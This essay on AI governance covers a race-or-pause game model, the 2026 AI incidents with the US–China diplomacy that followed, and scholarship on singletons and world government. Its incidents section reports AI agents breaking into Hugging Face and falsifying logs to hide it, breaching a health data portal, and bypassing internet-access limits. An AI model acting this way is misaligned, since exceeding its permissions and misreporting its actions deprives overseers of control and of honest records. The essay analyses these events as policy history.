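*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. The model assumes that a winner that paused never loses control, while a winner that raced does so 15 per cent of the time, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

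Racing also makes a state faster. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, its chance when it races against a paused rival is:

P / (P + (1 − P) × e^(−B))

B, the boost from racing, equals 0.15 divided by σ, which measures how uncertain everybody is about what it takes to build superintelligence. With a low σ of 0.1, B is 1.5. For two equally strong states, P is 0.5, so racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

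Now suppose that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that losing control would be four times as bad as winning would be good (C = 4). If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.50 to each. A state that races against a paused rival wins 82 per cent of the time, but each win carries a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Each win is therefore worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25, and racing is worth about 0.20. The same method gives the other two results.

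| Payoff to a state when C = 4 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| It races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state that expects its rival to pause should therefore pause too, and one that expects its rival to race should race. This is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. It is one of four strategic worlds in the model:

- In Preemption, both states race. For two equal states with the values above, this happens when C is below about 1.6.
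- In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause but will race if they expect the other to. This covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause without needing any assurance. Equal states reach it when C is above about 8.9.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose that the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and that C is 2. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, but the follower can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing.

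The trust a state needs falls quickly as the danger grows. When C is 2, a state in the equal contest should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. When C is 4, 31 per cent is enough. Imperfect monitoring might therefore support a pause between badly frightened governments, but not between those that are only mildly worried.

A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because a state that doubts it would win by racing has less reason to accept the risk.

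The model may be too favorable to a moratorium. In it, a state that pauses can still win, and the 0.50 for a mutual pause comes entirely from each side's chance of building superintelligence first and safely. That is closer to two states competing carefully than to two that have stopped development. A real moratorium would leave both with roughly what they have now, to which the model assigns no value. The model also has only two players, who choose once and cannot cheat on a promise to pause.

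Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a higher C. They cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists, the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and an order by President Biden that required companies to share safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of the preprint's seven authors also have a stake in the conclusion, because they work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The model remains useful because it shows which beliefs would have to change. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", which implies a low C. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he has also said "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred term, "super intelligence". That implies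 a W close to 1, and a leader who holds both beliefs would race.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were running on OpenAI's models in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

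The companies reacted first. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, published by Axios in August, reported that OpenAI had suspended part of its training for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company halted further work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord*.

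The United States and China also held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and neither side defined which incidents to report through it or what information to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

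On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check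 compliance.

The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November, and United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that they had set it for the 27th. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of how long the improvement in relations can last.

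### Did the incidents cause the diplomacy?

The July breach and the September agreement between rivals fit the crisis route at most partly, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. The incidents cannot have caused the decision to talk, though they may have given the two governments a reason to carry it out. Bessent said in May that the governments wanted to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors". Another concern was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because hackers might exploit it.

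They are more likely to have contributed to the incident channel. In May the stated worry was that outsiders would misuse AI, whereas the September agreement covered cases where AI itself had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two countries would likely use the channel if an agent entered computers in either country without authorisation, which is very close to what happened to Hugging Face. This suggests that the breach influenced the agreement, but public records do not show what the negotiators discussed.

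The link is clearest for the companies. OpenAI halted its work in September in response to what its own agents had done. It could act quickly because it didn't need a rival's consent to stop its own training. The incidents were probably one of several causes of the White House accord, since some company leaders had also publicly called for a slower pace.

The shock in July did the least to shape the understanding on military AI, because Xi and Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends that idea to other major operations.

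| Step in 2026 | What came before | Earlier design | Authority handed over | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Agents' breaches | Companies' own safety rules | None | Temporary |
| White House accord | Breaches and calls for a slower pace | Companies' existing safety commitments | None; voluntary | Too early to judge |
| US–China dialogue | Agreement in May, before the July breach | Earlier talks on AI | None | First round held; second unconfirmed |
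| Incident channel | July breach | Cold War hotline | None | No opening date announced |
| Human control of military AI | Years of concern about autonomous weapons | Nuclear understanding of 2024 | None; unwritten | No way to check compliance |

So far the year resembles 1963 more than 1945. The hotline and partial test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis also left the superpowers with no authority above them. The new measures are weaker than the test ban, which was a binding treaty, as they are not. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

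The breach of Hugging Face was also a mild shock that did not kill anyone or bring down a power grid, so it is a weak test of what a disaster might do. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, expects military AI to make deadly mistakes repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider, and he wants them to work out the dangers before that happens. His advice fits earlier crises, in which governments often used plans prepared beforehand. Governments now have several ideas for a moratorium but no agreed way to verify one.

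A working channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other would be a modest start. Triolo thinks that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on when to notify each other. The channel will face its first real test when one government has to report an accident that reveals how advanced its own systems have become.

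## Does the way an order forms affect how it rules and how long it lasts?

If the United States and China gave a common body power over advanced AI, the terms would depend partly on when they did it. If they were evenly matched, each would insist on safeguards against the other. If one had already won the AI race, it could dictate the terms. After a disaster, both might be frightened enough to accept almost any terms.

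### What each route leaves behind

When states unite gradually, they can test a common institution while it is still weak. They can also leave, as Britain left the European Union, which makes them harder to mistreat. But every government whose consent is necessary can demand concessions, and these may become permanent. The small American states won equal votes in the Senate in 1787, and under the constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. California now has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two senators. The consent of governments is also not the same as the consent of the people they rule. The bargain of 1787 gave slave states extra seats in the House for enslaved people, who could not vote.

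A crisis can break a deadlock because refusing to act begins to look more dangerous than giving way. The new rules then tend to favour whoever is strong when governments write them. The five powers that took permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 still hold them, while India, now the most populous country, does not have one.

Emergency powers can also outlive the emergency. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties with a decree that stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards when war broke out in 1939 and kept them until a newly elected government abolished them in 1952, seven years after the war ended. Unlike Germans under Hitler, British voters could still replace their rulers, so a world authority founded in an emergency would need some way for people to remove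 its leaders.

Orders founded by force seem to be most dangerous when they are new. *Singleton*, a forum post on the risks of a single world government, suggests that regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a violent change, and that severe declines become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. Its author calls this a very informal reading of history. The Qin dynasty fits it well. Rebels destroyed the dynasty within fifteen years after it unified China, but the order it had founded by force lasted much longer, as the Han dynasty kept much of the Qin administration and ruled for most of the next four centuries.

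### Sharing the gains before anyone has won

The winner of a technological race might form a singleton and keep most of the gains. Bostrom points out that a singleton formed beforehand could share them more fairly.

An agreement to share the gains from a technology is easier to reach before anyone knows who will develop it first. Suppose that ten countries have an equal chance of being first to develop a technology worth 1,000, and that the winner will keep everything. Each can expect 100 on average, and an agreement to divide the gains equally would give each the same amount without the risk of getting nothing. Once one country has won, the same agreement would require it to give up 900. Agreement becomes harder even before then if a favourite emerges, because a country with a 40 per cent chance of winning can expect 400 on average and will want far more than a tenth.

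A promise to share would not be enough, because the winner could break it. The countries would need a common authority that controlled the technology before anyone had perfected it, as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. But governments that agreed this early would be designing the authority before they understood the technology, and they might write today's inequalities into its rules.

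### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a more urgent reason to act early. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

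- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

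His main example starts from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and before long any capable science student could have destroyed a city.

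Punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide, so if each tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

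Policing citizens cannot prevent dangers that come from states. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first, rival governments would be tempted to use it however well they watched their citizens. Bostrom thinks such dangers require a global authority that can compel states to cooperate. Some dangers require both policing and a global authority. If one person with a home laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put every other country at risk.

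Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to act if they waited until such a danger appeared, as they might prefer to do. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system would also take years to build. Yet a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Losing a few cities would probably produce strong public support for drastic measures, but a danger that gave no such warning might never produce that support.

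Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the risk. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could make tyranny less likely by preventing a more reckless one begun in a crisis. This is true only if the reckless project was likely to happen anyway. Otherwise, the careful project would create the means for tyranny without preventing a worse project.

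He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also takes no position on whether the world should create such powers, and recommends starting with narrower steps such as closer oversight of biological laboratories. His argument does not favour consent over force. Under this hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everybody would do as well as a treaty, so any preference for a fair or legitimate order has to rest on other grounds.

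In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

### Could a world tyranny last?

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thinks a global political order could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. In a chapter he summarised on Econlib (2005), he began by asking why the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live more normally after Mao died.

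In Caplan's view, a totalitarian regime can last only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But a regime with freer and more successful rivals has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind. Those leaders then see how other people live and may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders from seeing any alternative.

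Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years, though he called the figure guesswork. He warned people who want countries to unite against global dangers that "unification itself is the greater threat", a warning he repeated on Econlib (2008).

Judging by the historical record, Caplan's figure of 5 per cent is probably high. Taagepera found that large states typically stayed above half their peak size for 130 years. If a world government had an even chance of surviving each period of 130 years, its chance of lasting a thousand would be about 1 in 200. Caplan's figure is ten times that, and the 1 in 200 already assumes that such a government is certain to appear. He could reply that past empires all had rivals and mortal rulers, and that a future world government might have neither.

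Assadi describes technologies that could remove the problem of succession. If people stopped ageing, a leader could stay in power indefinitely. An advanced AI system that enforced the laws would not die of old age either, and its owners could copy it, correct errors in its memory and reset it if its goals began to drift. Assadi discusses these technologies as ways for humanity to choose its own future, but a dictator could also use them.

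The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" because they would have nowhere else to go. By contrast, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post argued that a world dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for seizing more power. But dictators can also find enemies at home, as Stalin did when he accused millions of his own citizens of treason.

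80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* stresses that a stable totalitarian regime would first have to gain control of much of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and political change. A benevolent world government that turned totalitarian would already control much of the world, which is why Caplan worries more about well-meant unification than about conquest.

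### Would a government without rivals decay?

Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that a world government might fail in a different way, by slowly losing its ability to adapt. His clearest analogy is to large software systems, in which each change makes the parts depend more on one another and the next change harder, until the owners throw the system away and start again. Legal codes also grow more tangled with age, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. Competition normally limits the damage because newcomers replace whatever has decayed, but a world government would have no newcomers to replace it.

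He also cites a 2023 study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and three colleagues, which found that the risk of a state's ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. These states had rivals who could exploit their weakness, so the study shows that states became more fragile as they aged, but not how long one would last if nobody could attack it.

Decay and collapse are separate dangers. Hanson notes that old firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die. A world government might likewise become rigid and wasteful yet survive for centuries because nothing could replace it. He allows that systems can sometimes renew themselves, as when the emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified in the sixth century, and asks whether a very simple, modular government would decay less.

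In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson decided he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that worked well but pursued bad goals. He has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which voters set goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He now fears it could make a world government more competent without improving its aims.

### Could any order last for ever?

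Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it began. But Wendt holds that an order that denies some of its people equal recognition will eventually break up because those people will keep resisting.

Wendt and Bostrom differ on whether rulers will always need the people they rule. Wendt's argument is strongest if they do. Masters have needed slaves to work, and dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders, so resistance could do them great harm. If machines did the work and the policing, a ruler could ignore the resentment of people whose help he no longer needed. Wendt's theory might then fail to predict the future even if it describes the past correctly. But the possibility Bostrom raises depends on technologies that do not yet exist in the form he imagines, and on rulers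 who never quarrel among themselves.

*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a short essay, doubts that a singleton could prevent every threat to its existence, as Bostrom's definition requires, because perhaps no agency could survive the end of the universe. The universe might run down until nothing could process information, or a change in the vacuum of space might spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The objection is correct if Bostrom's definition covers natural threats. It matters little in practice, because the essay's definition of these threats excludes any that an agency could bring about, such as rebellion or attack by a rival. If a government could defeat every rebel and rival until the stars burned out, the people living under it could treat it as permanent.

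### How long international organisations live

No singleton has ever existed, but many international organisations have formed and later ended. In *Death of international organizations* (2018), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. She was testing scholars' earlier assumption, which Keohane's theory implies, that such bodies rarely die. Some expired with their founding treaties, members closed others, and wars between members destroyed still others. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identified outside shocks as a leading factor in these deaths, so shocks destroy common institutions as well as helping to create them.

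Counting how many of these organisations formally exist can still overstate how well they are doing. The political scientist Julia Gray found that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The others were either dead or "zombies", which carried on without achieving much.

Researchers disagree about what helps organisations survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that a large and varied membership helps. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and found only one significant factor, the size of the permanent staff. A large staff can look for new tasks, find allies and resist attempts to close the organisation. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, so a large staff may partly reflect support that would have kept the organisation alive anyway.

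Major international organisations die less often than minor ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) counted 21 such deaths since 1815. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that successors took over legal arrangements or assets from 21 of the 26 closed major organisations it studied. Closed organisations can also influence the design of later ones, as the International Refugee Organization did for the UN refugee agency and the League of Nations did for the United Nations, which had the League as a model to improve on.

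### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term has tested these findings. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 31 of them connected to the United Nations. They included the 1992 climate convention, under which the Paris Agreement was adopted, and the UN's panel of climate scientists. Because the United States remained a UN member, it could leave some UN offices only by refusing to take part or pay.

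WHO had relied on the United States for roughly a sixth of its funding. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and began cutting nearly a quarter of its staff. Its other members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent. WHO has survived, and its members were still negotiating over the Pandemic Agreement in November 2026, but it has fewer people to deal with the next outbreak.

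Earlier withdrawals suggest that an international body can outlast the loss of its strongest member. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that an organisation is more likely to die as the share of its members that leave increases. But organisations tend to survive when a dominant regional power leaves, and that power often returns after reforms. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has followed this pattern. The United States left it in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. By July 2025, when the United States announced a third departure for the end of December 2026, it provided only about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, because the agency had come to rely on other donors.

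Earlier cases are a limited guide because the data behind these findings end around 2015, before one leading power had left so many organisations at once. Counting members also hides differences in money and power, since the United States counted as only one of WHO's 194 members. The clearest damage so far has been to what the organisations can do, which studies of their deaths do not measure.

These lifetimes are better evidence about the gradual route than about an established singleton. On the gradual route, a common body has to survive long enough to gain new powers, and more than a third of those founded since 1815 did not survive. A singleton would not depend on voluntary contributions and its members could not freely leave, so it would not end in the ways weak organisations most commonly do. Empires are closer to a singleton in power, but they had foreign rivals, which a singleton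 would lack.

The findings about staff and money may carry over better. If WHO had been able to tax people directly, Trump's decision would have harmed it much less. An organisation with its own taxes and a large permanent staff would also be much harder for its members to close if it began to abuse its power.
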